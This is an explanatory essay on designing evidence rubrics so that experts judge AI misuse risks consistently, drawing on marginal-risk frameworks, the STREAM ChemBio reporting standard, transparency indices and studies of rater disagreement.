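# Evidence rubrics for consistent expert judgements of risk across different domains

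## What an evidence rubric is and why experts disagree without one

An evidence rubric is a scoring guide that lists, for each question an assessor must answer, what evidence to look for and what score to give for each amount of it. Organisations use rubrics when several people must judge the same thing and the result should not depend on who judges it. For risks from artificial intelligence (AI), the assessors are usually specialists, though a language model can also apply a rubric. They judge cases from different risk domains, which are classes of harm that an organisation assesses as a unit, such as biological misuse, cyberattack or loss of privacy.

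Two careful experts can read the same documents about an AI model that writes convincing fraudulent emails and disagree about whether the risk is serious. They may have relied on different evidence, understood the question differently, wanted different amounts of proof, or held different values. If they answer only yes or no, we can't tell which of these explains the disagreement.

### Where the answers part

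Experts given the same documents may still rely on different evidence, because each also draws on what they have read before. *Why do experts disagree?* (Deroover, Knight and colleagues, 2022) lists ten causes of disagreement, drawn from the research literature and interviews, and one of them is unequal access to evidence. Some experts cannot read paywalled journals, new data take time to spread, and companies may have reasons to withhold their own data. The usual remedy is an evidence file, a common set of documents from which all assessors score a case.

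Experts also disagree because the question they are asked is ambiguous. "Serious" can mean likely, or grave if it happens, or worse than before the model existed. Deroover and colleagues give an example from nutrition, where experts argue about the health effects of wine partly because they disagree on whether studies of alcohol in general count. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, found a similar problem in the debate over AI models that anyone can download. They checked seven published studies of misuse against six questions and found only one study complete; the others had covered different parts of the problem. Two researchers can reach different conclusions and both be right about the question they answered. One observes that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens and reports a risk. The other observes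 that the same information is already on the internet and reports little marginal risk, which is the risk a technology adds to what existing technologies already make possible.

Experts who answer the same question from the same documents can still disagree about how much proof is enough. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) describes two assessors who scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3, using frozen sets of documents. They gave identical scores to 18 of 30 controls and came within one level of each other on 29. The differences clustered where a document described a control in prose but offered no separate file to inspect. Readers differ on whether such a description is enough without seeing the thing itself.

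Documents are less able to resolve disagreements about values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) compares two guests of the Lex Fridman podcast on AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda argues that talking to an AI can measurably reduce loneliness. Andrew Huberman does not contest the measurements but questions whether comfort from an artificial partner counts as the good that Kuyda set out to measure. Another loneliness study would not settle that question.

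Koçak and colleagues also tried to count the causes of disagreement, using language models to break the podcast guests' arguments into premises and find where an optimist and a pessimist made incompatible claims. On existential risk, 40.1% of the root disagreements (those that did not follow from another disagreement) concerned what causes what, 25.7% concerned forecasts, and 11.1% concerned values. Statements of current fact made up 38.6% of the premises but only 19.0% of the root disagreements. These percentages come from free conversation, so they do not carry over to a panel of assessors reviewing a file. They do suggest that assessors given the same facts will still disagree a good deal, because much of the disagreement is about mechanisms and the future. Assessors can at least be required to write down those beliefs as part of a rubric, and one of the six questions that Kapoor and colleagues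 use is about assumptions and uncertainty.

Some causes on the ten-item list lie outside a rubric's reach altogether. Incompetence and financial interest are problems of choosing the assessors.

In practice, several causes can be present at once, and a rubric does not always separate them. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a rubric of eight criteria to score the same 360 chatbot replies to invented mental-health messages. They first had 90 minutes of calibration, in which they scored shared cases for practice and then discussed them, but they still disagreed badly. On one criterion, how clearly a reply set out the limits of an AI, one psychiatrist gave 2 out of 5 to 92% of the replies, including 96% of those that a particular colleague had given a 4.

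Interviews showed why the psychiatrists' scores differed. The strict psychiatrist gave a high score only if the reply said outright that it came from an AI and not from a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that this is a conflict of values that better measurement cannot resolve. They seem right about the values but too pessimistic about the scores. Raters can check for an explicit disclaimer by reading the reply, so a rubric that required one for a 4 would probably have brought the two psychiatrists' scores much closer. But whoever wrote that requirement would have decided the value question for the whole panel, and the lenient psychiatrist would have had to score by a standard he or she rejects.

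### Severe, selective and changeable assessors

*Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, begins with disagreement in criminal sentencing. In one study the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years on average. Three kinds of noise contribute to such a gap. Level noise arises because some judges are tougher than others across the board, and occasion noise because the same judge decides differently when tired or in a bad mood. The rest is pattern noise. If two judges rank ten cases from the most to the least deserving of punishment, their rankings will differ even after allowing for general toughness, because one is harder on repeat offenders, say, or on those who hurt vulnerable victims. Sibony and Sunstein say that pattern noise is in many cases the largest of the three, and they trace it to the judges' own values and tastes.

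These errors need different remedies. An assessor who scores everything half a point too severely is easy to spot and correct for. When an assessor is too severe only on certain cases or questions, there is no such simple correction, and those cases or questions need a closer look. Inconsistency in one person's scoring can be detected only if that person scores the same case twice.

The psychiatrists' scores show how easily one pattern of disagreement can be mistaken for another. The most lenient psychiatrist averaged 4.19 and the strictest 3.64, but they differed by 1.69 points on the limits criterion, 1.24 on empathy, and at most 0.73 on any other. The averages alone would suggest a uniform difference in strictness. The harm scores are also ambiguous, because Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every criterion when they set out their method, but treat high scores on the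 two harm criteria as meaning more harm when they report results. The strictest psychiatrist's harm scores averaged above 4.7, so this person was either strict throughout, if high scores mean more harm, or strict about manner but lenient about harm, if 5 is the best score.

### The parts of a rubric

In *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (ASCD, 1997), education researcher James Popham names three essential features of a rubric: the criteria, a description of each level of quality, and a scoring strategy. An evidence rubric needs a slightly finer division. It has questions, each with a statement of the expected evidence and a scale made up of levels. Anchors are descriptions or examples that define what a level means. A combining rule turns the scores on the questions into an overall result. An item is one question applied to one assessed case, and is the smallest thing that gets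 a score.

Kapoor and colleagues score each question in their framework as clear, partial or absent. The illustrative entry below is based on their question about existing defences.

| Part | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the study show how well existing defences already stop this misuse? |
| Expected evidence | The main technical and legal defences by name, with a source on how well each one works |
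| Level: absent | The study names no defence |
| Level: partial | The study names at least one defence but falls short of "clear" |
| Level: clear | The study names the main defences and cites evidence on how well each one works |
| Anchor for "partial" | A study of fraudulent email that mentions spam filters but not how much they catch |
| Combining rule | The study counts as evidence of added risk only if no question scores "absent" |

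The score in this entry measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk. Kapoor and colleagues marked a 2023 study of targeted email fraud as not addressing existing defences, but they note that such a gap does not make a study wrong. It means that the study alone does not demonstrate added risk. A low score also does not show that the risk is small, and assessors who forget this will report a lack of research as a sign of safety.

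The question can stay the same for another risk domain while the expected evidence changes. For sexual images made without consent, for instance, the defences to look for include the removal of images by online platforms. A domain module is the part of a rubric that specifies the evidence for one domain, under questions common to all domains. If independent scores still differ at the end, the organisation needs adjudication, a procedure for turning them into one recorded score.

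### Checklists, opinions and probabilities

A bare checklist would reduce the sample entry to "discusses existing defences: yes or no". That works well when a clerk only needs to confirm that a developer has filed a required report. It is a poor way to judge quality, because a passing mention of spam filters gets the same tick as a careful review of how well they perform.

An expert with no form to fill in can raise a danger that nobody thought to ask about, but experts working this way are less consistent with one another. The classic measurement of this inconsistency comes from essay grading. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had 53 readers from six fields grade 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-point scale, and deliberately gave them no common standard. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least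 seven. The median correlation between readers was 0.31, where 1 would mean that two readers ranked the papers in the same order. More than half of the variation came from chance or personal preference.

A numerical probability is more precise than either. Unlike a rubric score, it can be multiplied by the size of a loss, compared across domains and, if the forecast period ends soon enough, checked against what happened. For remote and disputed risks, these advantages shrink. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them for the probability that it causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group answered 20% and the sceptics 0.12%, a ratio of more than 160 to 1. In a separate forecasting tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion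 between specialists and skilled generalist forecasters did not materially change either side's forecasts.

The way a question is asked can affect the answer as much as who answers it. A critic's forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), describes a 2023 survey by the institute on human extinction by 2100. Respondents who answered in per cent gave a median of 5%. When asked for odds in the form "one in X", respondents gave a median of about one in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of 750,000.

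A rubric could have shown whether the two groups disagreed about the evidence for a mechanism, the strength of defences or an assumption about the future. Their estimates of 20% and 0.12% cannot show this, though a rubric would not have closed the gap between them. An organisation that has to weigh costs will still want a probability, and can ask for one after experts have set out the evidence in the rubric.

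### Agreement, reliability and validity

Agreement is how often, or how nearly, assessors give the same item the same score. It is easy to compute but also easy to misread. Suppose two assessors each mark 95 of the same 100 cases as "partial" and five as "clear", and no case is marked "clear" by both. They agree on 90 cases, but all 90 are "partial", so their scores don't show which cases differ from the rest.

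Reliability is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases and not from the assessors. A common measure for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which analysts can calculate for a single assessor or for the average of several. For the three psychiatrists, the single-assessor ICC, pooled over all criteria, was 0.27, so only about 27% of the variation reflected differences between the chatbot replies. For scores in categories, kappa measures agreement corrected for chance. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it allows for many assessors, missing scores and ordered levels.

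Neither property guarantees validity, which is whether the scores measure what they are meant to measure. For example, five assessors in early 2024 might judge whether a language model adds to the risk of biological attack, using a rubric that asks only whether the model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens. After testing the model, all five score "clear" and conclude that it has raised the risk. They agree perfectly, but they are wrong because the information was already public. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from that year in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding what an attacker would need. A later, more capable model might add real risk, but this rubric could not distinguish it from the first. Sibony and Sunstein compare this kind of failure to five shooters whose shots land close together, below and to the left of the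 bullseye.

Pressure for agreement can make this worse. In *The Trouble with Rubrics*, Kohn quotes the education scholar Linda Mabry's observation that scorers agree more easily on things like spelling and organisation. Kohn objects that people reach agreement by accepting someone else's narrow criteria. Popham accepts that detailed scoring rules tend to raise agreement, but warns against mistaking the test for the skill it is meant to measure. In risk assessment, the equivalent of spelling is anything an assessor can count, such as the number of safety tests a company has published.

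### From essay marking to AI risk

The word "rubric" comes from *ruber*, Latin for red, after the large red letters with which monks began the sections of a copied book. Popham traces its modern sense to the specialists who scored students' compositions and called their scoring rules rubrics. Vanguri, in *What Scoring Rubrics Teach Students (and Teachers) about Style*, dates the modern rubric to the 1961 essay study, because Diederich and colleagues went on to sort the readers' comments into 55 categories and then into five factors: ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording. Writers and editors stood out for rewarding flavour, but otherwise a reader's profession was a poor guide to what they would reward.

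Medical researchers adapted the approach to appraise clinical trials. In *RoB 2* (Sterne, Savović and colleagues, 2019), assessors answer factual questions that lead them to one of three levels of concern about bias. Auditors of industrial and software processes similarly score a procedure by the records that show people following it.

The use of rubrics in AI is recent, and people use them to score quite different things. Kapoor and colleagues scored published research, the security framework scores technical controls, the psychiatrists scored a chatbot's replies, and some organisations now grade whole companies on safety. The broadest use so far is probably *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk on a five-level severity rubric. The experts gave low ratings to one of these risks, harm to AI systems themselves, but their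 comments showed that the framing of the question had affected those ratings. The study therefore left the item out of its figures and cautioned against reading the scores as a judgement that the risk is unimportant. The study probably undercounts harm to animals for the same reason.

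## Writing the questions and stating the evidence each one expects

The author of a rubric starts from a broad judgement, such as whether AI models make cyberattacks worse, and breaks it into questions that assessors can answer one at a time. Kapoor and colleagues made an early attempt at this for AI in February 2024. They were writing about open models, the kind that anyone can download, and they adapted their questions from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. They argued that any study of misuse should cover six points:

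1. the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources
2. the existing risk, meaning the harm of this kind that people already do without open models
3. the existing defences
4. the evidence of marginal risk
5. how easily defenders could respond to a new risk
6. the uncertainties and assumptions behind the analysis

### Splitting the judgement

Two questions are worth asking separately if a case could score high on one and low on the other, as with existing risk and marginal risk. In 2023, Thiel and colleagues found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the child sexual abuse material on forums where people share it. The existing level was low, but they had strong evidence that open models would add to the problem.

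Existing defences and new defences are harder to keep apart. A spam filter is clearly an existing defence and a detector that nobody has built yet is clearly a new one, but many defences fall between the two. When Kapoor and colleagues marked a 2023 report by Seger and colleagues, they counted the same discussion of bug bounties (payments to people who report security flaws) under both questions and gave a "partial" for each.

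A rubric needs a rule for evidence that fits two questions. In *Who is Responsible?*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) scored 20 sets of AI safety tests on ten criteria. When a test involved several kinds of risk, they assigned it to the one its designers had stated as their main objective. A simpler rule would work for defences, counting those already in use on the day of scoring as existing and all others as new.

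The rubric may also need to split the harm into separate items. Kapoor and colleagues complain that researchers who discuss the cybersecurity risks of open models often lump different threats together. Seger and colleagues wrote mainly about creating malware, which is a different activity from finding flaws in other people's software and leaves different evidence. If both fell under a single item called "cyberattack", experts would count evidence about one as evidence about the other.

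### Topics without a standard of evidence

Kapoor and colleagues applied their six points to one published study for each of seven kinds of misuse, with these results:

| Misuse studied | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | New defences | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted email fraud | clear | partial | absent | absent | partial | absent |
| Cyberattack | partial | absent | partial | absent | partial | absent |
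| Disinformation | clear | partial | absent | absent | partial | clear |
| Biological misuse | clear | absent | partial | absent | absent | absent |
| Voice-cloning fraud | clear | partial | partial | partial | partial | clear |
| Non-consensual intimate images | clear | partial | absent | partial | partial | absent |
| Child sexual abuse material | clear | clear | clear | clear | clear | clear |

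Of the 42 marks, 13 are "clear", 15 "partial" and 14 "absent". The studies described threats well but did poorly at showing marginal risk, where only one is marked "clear" and four are marked "absent". Kapoor and colleagues picked a single study for each misuse, and all seven studies appeared before the six points did, so it would be unfair to conclude that six-sevenths of the research was bad.

Rubric authors can learn more from the reasons Kapoor and colleagues give for their marks. In the column on existing defences, Hazell's study of email fraud scored "absent" because it briefly discussed some defences but hardly analysed how well they work. Musser's study of disinformation also scored "absent" because it mentioned the efforts of social media companies and model developers without analysing their effectiveness. Seger and colleagues scored "partial" for giving some examples of defences,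 again without analysing in depth how much they help. It is hard to see how the third description differs from the first two.

The same thing happens with new defences. Gopal and colleagues proposed legal liability and insurance to address biological misuse but offered no evidence that either would work, so Kapoor and colleagues rated them "absent". They rated Lakatos's work on intimate images "partial" because it included some discussion of companies such as PayPal refusing to serve the sites involved, though they found no significant analysis of defences there either.

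A second team could have applied the same six points to the same studies and reversed several of these marks, and nothing in the framework would show which team was right. Kapoor and colleagues name the steps of a complete analysis well, but they don't set a standard of evidence for each step. To their credit, they published a reason for every mark, with references to the sections they relied on, and readers couldn't see the inconsistency without those reasons.

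The remedy is to name the observable facts that bear on each question. "Some discussion" and "in-depth analysis" describe an assessor's impression, whereas two readers of the same document can agree on whether it contains an observable fact. For a question about existing defences, these facts include the name of a defence, the organisation that runs it, a figure for how much misuse it stops, and the source of that figure. The sample entry in the previous section gives "partial" to any study that names at least one defence, so the studies by Hazell, Musser and Seger would probably all have scored the same under it.

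Under that rule, experts can easily agree on "partial", but a researcher can earn it by naming a defence in half a sentence. The rubric's author has to decide how much evidence each level should require.

### Minimum evidence and full credit

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) made that decision for one narrow subject in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. STREAM is a standard for what an AI company should disclose about its tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities in the model report, the document that accompanies a new model. Each of its 28 criteria states a minimum, which earns half a point, and the evidence needed for full credit, which earns a whole point. Two of the criteria follow, partly in their original words.

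| | What the test is for | Agreement between human graders |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | The report names the capability that each test measures and the threat it relates to, with "the type of actor, misuse vector, and enabling AI capabilities of concern" | The report must "state whether there was high agreement among graders" |
| Full credit | The report also links each test to a specific threat and gives "a brief justification stating why it is a suitable measure" | The report gives "an appropriate summary statistic", such as kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |
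| Special cases | The company may describe a threat once for the whole report; it must mention any major limits on a test's relevance | If no statistic is suitable, for instance because there are too few questions, the report must say so and describe the disagreements in words |

The first STREAM entry is similar to Kapoor and colleagues' question about the threat, but it lists what an acceptable answer must include. Seger and colleagues received a "partial" on Kapoor and colleagues' question even though their discussion of malware identified no clear attackers. A model report that left out the type of actor would not meet the STREAM minimum and would receive no credit.

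The second entry has a weaker minimum, because a company can get half a point by saying that its graders agreed well, without giving a figure or defining "well". It would be better if the minimum required a checkable fact and full credit required evidence that takes more work to produce, such as an account of where the graders disagreed and why.

McCaslin and colleagues rejected vague prompts, such as whether a report describes how a test was developed, because a company can satisfy them with almost any sentence. They preferred to ask what experience the question writers had in the field, or whether someone independent had reviewed the answer key. The three lead authors drafted their criteria separately before merging them, and 23 outside experts commented. Five people then used a near-final version to score two real model reports, and McCaslin and colleagues reworded criteria in response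 to the scorers' feedback.

The scoring rules leave some room for interpretation. Full marks require all of the minimum and "all or most" of the rest, so when the rest has only two elements, assessors may differ on whether one is enough. The rules also don't clearly cover a report that supplies most of the listed details but lacks one element of the minimum. It can't score half a point, which requires the whole minimum, but a zero is defined as lacking most of the information. The natural reading is a zero, and a new rubric can make this explicit by stating that an item lacking any part of the minimum scores "absent".

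Authors should write both levels before they open the evidence file, since they may otherwise set the levels to fit the evidence available. Similarly, for full credit on one STREAM criterion, a company must state which test scores would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company that registers a threshold of 60%, the average for science undergraduates on a multiple-choice laboratory test. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert laboratory skills, but one that scores higher might have them and needs further testing. Authors should likewise make clear in a rubric entry when a piece of evidence can strongly support one answer but only weakly support the other.

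STREAM measures only how well a company reports its tests. A company could run a badly designed test, describe it in full and earn full marks on every criterion that applies. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. They think the criteria would extend fairly easily to tests in other areas, such as cybersecurity. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the standard with three model reports that predate it. An author preparing a risk assessment can reuse the form of the entries but will have to write new content.

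### What does not count

Assessors also need a list of evidence to ignore. Without it, a generous assessor will give credit for anything relevant and a strict one will not, even though both are following the rubric.

In misuse research, the most important evidence for a rubric to exclude is a demonstration that shows what a model can do but doesn't compare it with a search engine or a library. Gopal and colleagues made no such comparison, so their study scored "absent" for marginal risk. The rubric should name the comparison it expects, because "worse than before" could mean worse than the internet, than older software, or than a closed model whose developer controls access to it. Kapoor and colleagues add that a closed model is not automatically a safe baseline, since users sometimes get round its safeguards.

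The rubric should also exclude repetition. Ten news articles about one leaked memo count as one piece of evidence, and the assessor should score the memo.

Raza and colleagues gave their reviewers a codebook that defined each criterion, the types of evidence that qualified, and the meaning of each score. Reviewers counted only what a set of tests explicitly measured and ignored anything the tests might reveal by accident. The codebook also ranked sources, with official papers and documentation first, then data sheets and public leaderboards, and finally widely cited third-party reports.

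That order makes sense for finding out what a test contains, since its designers know best, but it would be a poor one for finding out whether a company's safeguards work. Official documentation is the company's account of itself, and an independent test should outrank it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a nonprofit has experts grade the safety practices of nine AI companies, also prefers the companies' own documents to secondary reporting, but it credits investigative journalists with revealing practices that companies had not disclosed. Each question should therefore state its own ranking of sources.

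### Missing, secret and inapplicable evidence

An assessor who finds nothing in the file needs to know what to conclude. Perhaps nobody has done the research, or it exists but was left out of the file, or a company has the answer and won't publish it. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often has trouble distinguishing a company with poor safety practices from one that merely discloses little. To make this easier, it applied the same search procedure to all nine companies and sent each a 35-question survey, to which five replied.

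How to score undisclosed evidence depends on what the rubric measures. If it measures a company's openness or safety practices, a low score is reasonable, since the company can improve it by publishing. If it measures evidence of added risk, a low score rewards secrecy, because a company that hides its test results gets "absent", which careless readers will take as good news. The assessor should therefore record a reason beside every "absent". Three short codes are enough: "searched and found nothing", "exists but undisclosed" and "not searched".

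Under STREAM's stricter rule, assessors count only evidence that appears in the model report itself. If the designers of a test published scores for human experts but the company leaves those scores out of its report, the company gets no credit for them. This is sensible for a standard meant to give readers everything in one place. A risk assessment, however, should not ignore a published comparison because it appeared in a different document, and the person who compiles the evidence file should add it.

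Some evidence should stay secret. A full account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen could help someone else do the same. McCaslin and colleagues allow a company to leave out such details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute. The company must state in the report that it has done so, and the independent party must supply a statement about what it received. They also accept heavily redacted example questions, as long as readers can still see how difficult the task is.

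Attestation of this kind avoids penalising caution without letting companies hide weak work behind a claim of secrecy. But the assessor is now relying on someone else's judgement, so the rubric should also set a minimum standard for the attestation. A statement that the withheld details exist is much weaker evidence than a statement that they are adequate. The attesting organisation should say which it is confirming, what it saw, and what ties it has to the company. The Future of Life Institute's survey has useful wording on ties, asking companies about financial ties, governance ties and material commercial dependency for each outside evaluator.

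Questions that don't apply are easier to handle if the rubric's author foresees them. In STREAM, the criteria that apply depend on how the company ran its test. If the company also tested human experts for comparison, 23 of the 28 criteria apply to an open-ended test with human graders, and 20 apply to a multiple-choice test, because the questions about graders drop out. A company that did not test any humans must explain why a human comparison was impossible or uninformative, and offer some other way to interpret the score.

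STREAM works less well where it adds "where applicable" instead of a branch. If a report doesn't mention problems with the graders, an outsider cannot tell whether there were none or whether the company left them out. McCaslin and colleagues concede that poor compliance with these elements will often go unnoticed and may not affect the score. Their criterion on internal disagreement works better, because a company with no notable disagreements to report must say so. A rubric can apply that rule throughout by never treating a missing answer as "not applicable" and by requiring a reason from anyone who claims the exemption.

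### The cut-off date

All assessors should score the evidence as it stood on one date. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and published its index in July. It had chosen the companies using an earlier date, 11 April, and DeepSeek released a new model after that date. Keeping two dates is good practice because assessors have to choose what to assess first, and readers can then see which developments each decision left out.

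Assessors should leave evidence that arrives after the cut-off for the next round, however important it is. If one assessor raises a score because of a new result the others haven't read, the panel will appear to disagree about the case when its members have only read different things. The one exception should be when something already in the file is withdrawn or corrected, in which case the organisation should tell every assessor.

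The date should appear beside each score, not just in the report's title, because people copy individual scores into slides and policy papers.

### A worked entry for two harms

The entry below applies the question "is there evidence of added risk?" to two very different harms. The first is automated vulnerability discovery, in which software searches other software for flaws an attacker could exploit. The second is altered intimate images, in which someone makes sexual pictures of a real person without their consent. Most of the facts come from Kapoor and colleagues, who analysed both harms in early 2024, but the thresholds are new. The entry covers all AI models, and assessors note separately whether the model is open.

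| Part | Vulnerability discovery | Altered intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is there evidence that AI models help attackers find flaws beyond what older tools allow? | Is there evidence that AI models help people make such images beyond what older tools allow? |
| Comparison | Fuzzers, which bombard a program with unusual inputs until it fails, and free attack-testing kits such as Metasploit | Photoshop and face-swapping software |
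| Minimum evidence | A documented case in which a named model found previously unknown flaws in widely used software | A documented case in which a named model or service produced such images, with an account of what it made easier than the older tools did |
| Full credit | The minimum, plus a real attack that used such a flaw, or a controlled test in which people with an ordinary attacker's access broke into defended systems | The minimum, plus documented incidents with real victims |
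| Does not count | Advertisements for hacking tools; flaws that were already public; short pieces of code that a tester picked out because they contain a flaw | Totals that mix AI images with older methods; demonstrations with invented people |
| Secret evidence | Researchers may withhold details of unrepaired flaws if a named independent reviewer confirms them | The images stay out of the file; a court, the police or a victims' organisation confirms the facts |

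An item scores "absent" if it lacks any part of the minimum evidence, "partial" if it meets the minimum, and "clear" if it also meets the requirements for full credit. For an "absent" score, the assessor also records whether the evidence was not disclosed, not searched for, or searched for but not found. The question applies to every case, so assessors may not mark it inapplicable.

In the example of vulnerability discovery, the cut-off is 27 February 2024, the date of Kapoor and colleagues' paper. They knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models for this. Dark-web sellers were advertising tools that supposedly did it, but advertisements are on the excluded list. Kapoor and colleagues also showed a piece of code from a recently disclosed vulnerability to ChatGPT and to Llama 2, an open model, and both spotted the problem. That doesn't count either, because the flaw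 was public and a human had already found the right piece of code.

The evidence that came closest to qualifying was work by Liu and colleagues in 2023, which showed that language models could help OSS-Fuzz, a popular fuzzing tool, reach more code. The score is "absent" because the minimum requires a previously unknown flaw. A lenient assessor would be tempted to give a "partial", since a fuzzer that reaches more code may well find more flaws, but greater reach alone doesn't meet the minimum.

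If the cut-off moves to 3 June 2026, the score changes. By then Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in almost every major operating system and browser. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model also wrote working exploits for them without human guidance, and some runs cost less than $50. This easily meets the minimum, so the score rises to "partial". It does not reach "clear" because Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, so these results do not show what attackers have done or could do with the models available to them.

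Both scores are correct. Someone who quoted the 2024 score in 2026 without its date would be badly wrong, and a panel would look unreliable if its members had used different files.

The scope of the question affects the score as much as the date does. Kapoor and colleagues asked what open models add, and Mythos is not an open model. Under their narrower question, the Mythos result would not count as evidence, and the 2026 score would stay at "absent" unless the file held other evidence. An assessor who switched questions without saying so could report either a large change in risk or no change at all.

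Altered intimate images already scored "clear" in February 2024. People had used face-swapping software for years, and by 2020 one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open image models went further because users could adapt them to depict a particular person. Once someone had shared an adapted model, people with no technical skill could use it, often on an ordinary phone or laptop. Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents that demonstrably harmed real people. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for altered intimate images and low for vulnerability discovery.

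The images example also shows why an entry must specify whether the assessor is scoring a single study or the whole evidence file. Lakatos's study, scored alone, got only a "partial" for marginal risk because it linked the growth of image-making services to open models but did not compare those models with Photoshop or with closed ones. The whole file supplies that comparison. Kapoor and colleagues scored single studies in the earlier table, but an organisation assessing a risk should score the whole file.

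A harm that is rare or has never happened may have no incidents to document, so other evidence would need to be able to earn full credit. The entry for vulnerability discovery allows a controlled test for this reason, and an entry for biological misuse would depend almost entirely on such tests.

The sixth of Kapoor and colleagues' points can help an organisation decide when to score an item again. They based their view of vulnerability discovery on stated assumptions, including that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. An organisation can score the item again whenever one of these assumptions comes into doubt. For instance, if an open model matched what Mythos did, the first assumption would be in doubt, and the organisation should reopen the item immediately rather than at its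 next annual review.

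## Choosing the levels and the rule for combining scores

After deciding what evidence to expect, a rubric's designer must still choose how many levels each question has, what defines each level, and how to combine dozens of scores into one result. These choices can change which company or risk ranks highest. Three schemes for grading AI companies show how. One has two levels per question, another has six and the third has seven.

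### How many levels

A yes/no question has one boundary for assessors to dispute, a three-level scale has two, and a seven-level scale has six. An extra level can separate cases that a coarser scale would group together, but only if assessors mostly agree on which side of the new boundary a case falls. If they don't, the choice between the two levels depends mainly on who did the scoring.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index uses only yes/no questions to measure how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses the energy it used in the final training run. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, and the average was about 41. A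 hundred yes/no marks add up to a finely graded total, but no single mark shows how close a company came to earning it.

The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), explains the choice of this scale. Scorers could focus on one sharp distinction, which left less room for subjective judgement, and simple indicators overlapped less with one another. The researchers accepted that they would lose some information.

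In each edition of the index, two researchers scored every item independently and then discussed their differences. They agreed on 85.2% of 1,000 scores in 2023, on 85.3% of 1,400 in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), and on 89.4% of 1,300 in 2025. Scorers often agree by chance when there are only two possible answers, and for 2023 the team also reported kappa, which corrects for this, as 0.67. Wan and colleagues give no kappa for 2025, but it can be roughly estimated. The average score before companies responded was about 31 out of 100. If both scorers said yes to about 31% of items, they would agree by chance on about 57%, and kappa would be about 0.75.

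The better wording of the 2025 indicators may explain this improvement, but 55 of the 100 indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the list of companies also changed.

Some disagreements have nothing to do with the scale. In 2023, disagreements generally arose because one researcher had overlooked relevant information or because the two had interpreted the details of an indicator differently. Overlooked information can also hide behind agreement, since two scorers can easily agree on a "no" when neither has seen the evidence for a "yes". People still overlooked information in 2025. For the six companies that did not submit their own reports, the team ran an AI agent alongside its human searchers. On average, the agent found more than the humans did on 13 indicators per company, and the humans found more on eight. Companies then saw their draft scores and corrected or added to their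 disclosures, which raised the average by nearly ten points.

### Adjectives or facts

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a rubric for grading the policies in which AI companies set out how they will keep catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. The rubric has seven criteria, including credibility and external scrutiny, and 21 indicators that suggest what to look for. Graders give a framework one of six grades on each criterion. An A means the framework fully satisfies the criterion, a B that it mostly does, a C that it satisfies the core aspects, a D that it partially satisfies the criterion, an E that it minimally does, and an F that it fails completely.

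The line between "mostly" and "the core aspects" is hard to draw, and Alaga and colleagues concede that graders may struggle to tell the middle grades apart. Each grade also describes the room for improvement and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. A company that made an enormous effort but wrote a framework with major gaps would fit the description of an A in one respect and a D in another, and the rubric has no rule for choosing between them.

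Alaga and colleagues defend some of this vagueness because nobody can yet specify what a good framework contains. They have a point, since graders using a fixed list of facts can't give credit for a good safety measure that the list's author didn't think of. But a rubric made of adjectives depends heavily on graders interpreting them the same way. The paper has no evidence on whether they do, because its only grades are for five invented frameworks.

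The Transparency Index instead made its indicators more specific. Under one of the old indicators, a company earned a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". Wan and colleagues thought this too generous, since a company could earn the point by saying little more than that its language model can generate text. The company must now list the capabilities it specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. The old indicators also had no clear standard for when outsiders could reproduce a safety test, and the new ones require the company to publish its code and prompts. Two assessors can check whether the code is there, though a company could still publish code that is of little use.

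Stricter anchors make it harder to compare one year with the next. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. Some of the fall is real. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 and no longer does. But a company that disclosed the same things in both years could also have lost points under the stricter anchors. Comparing only the nine unchanged indicators would be fairer, but narrow.

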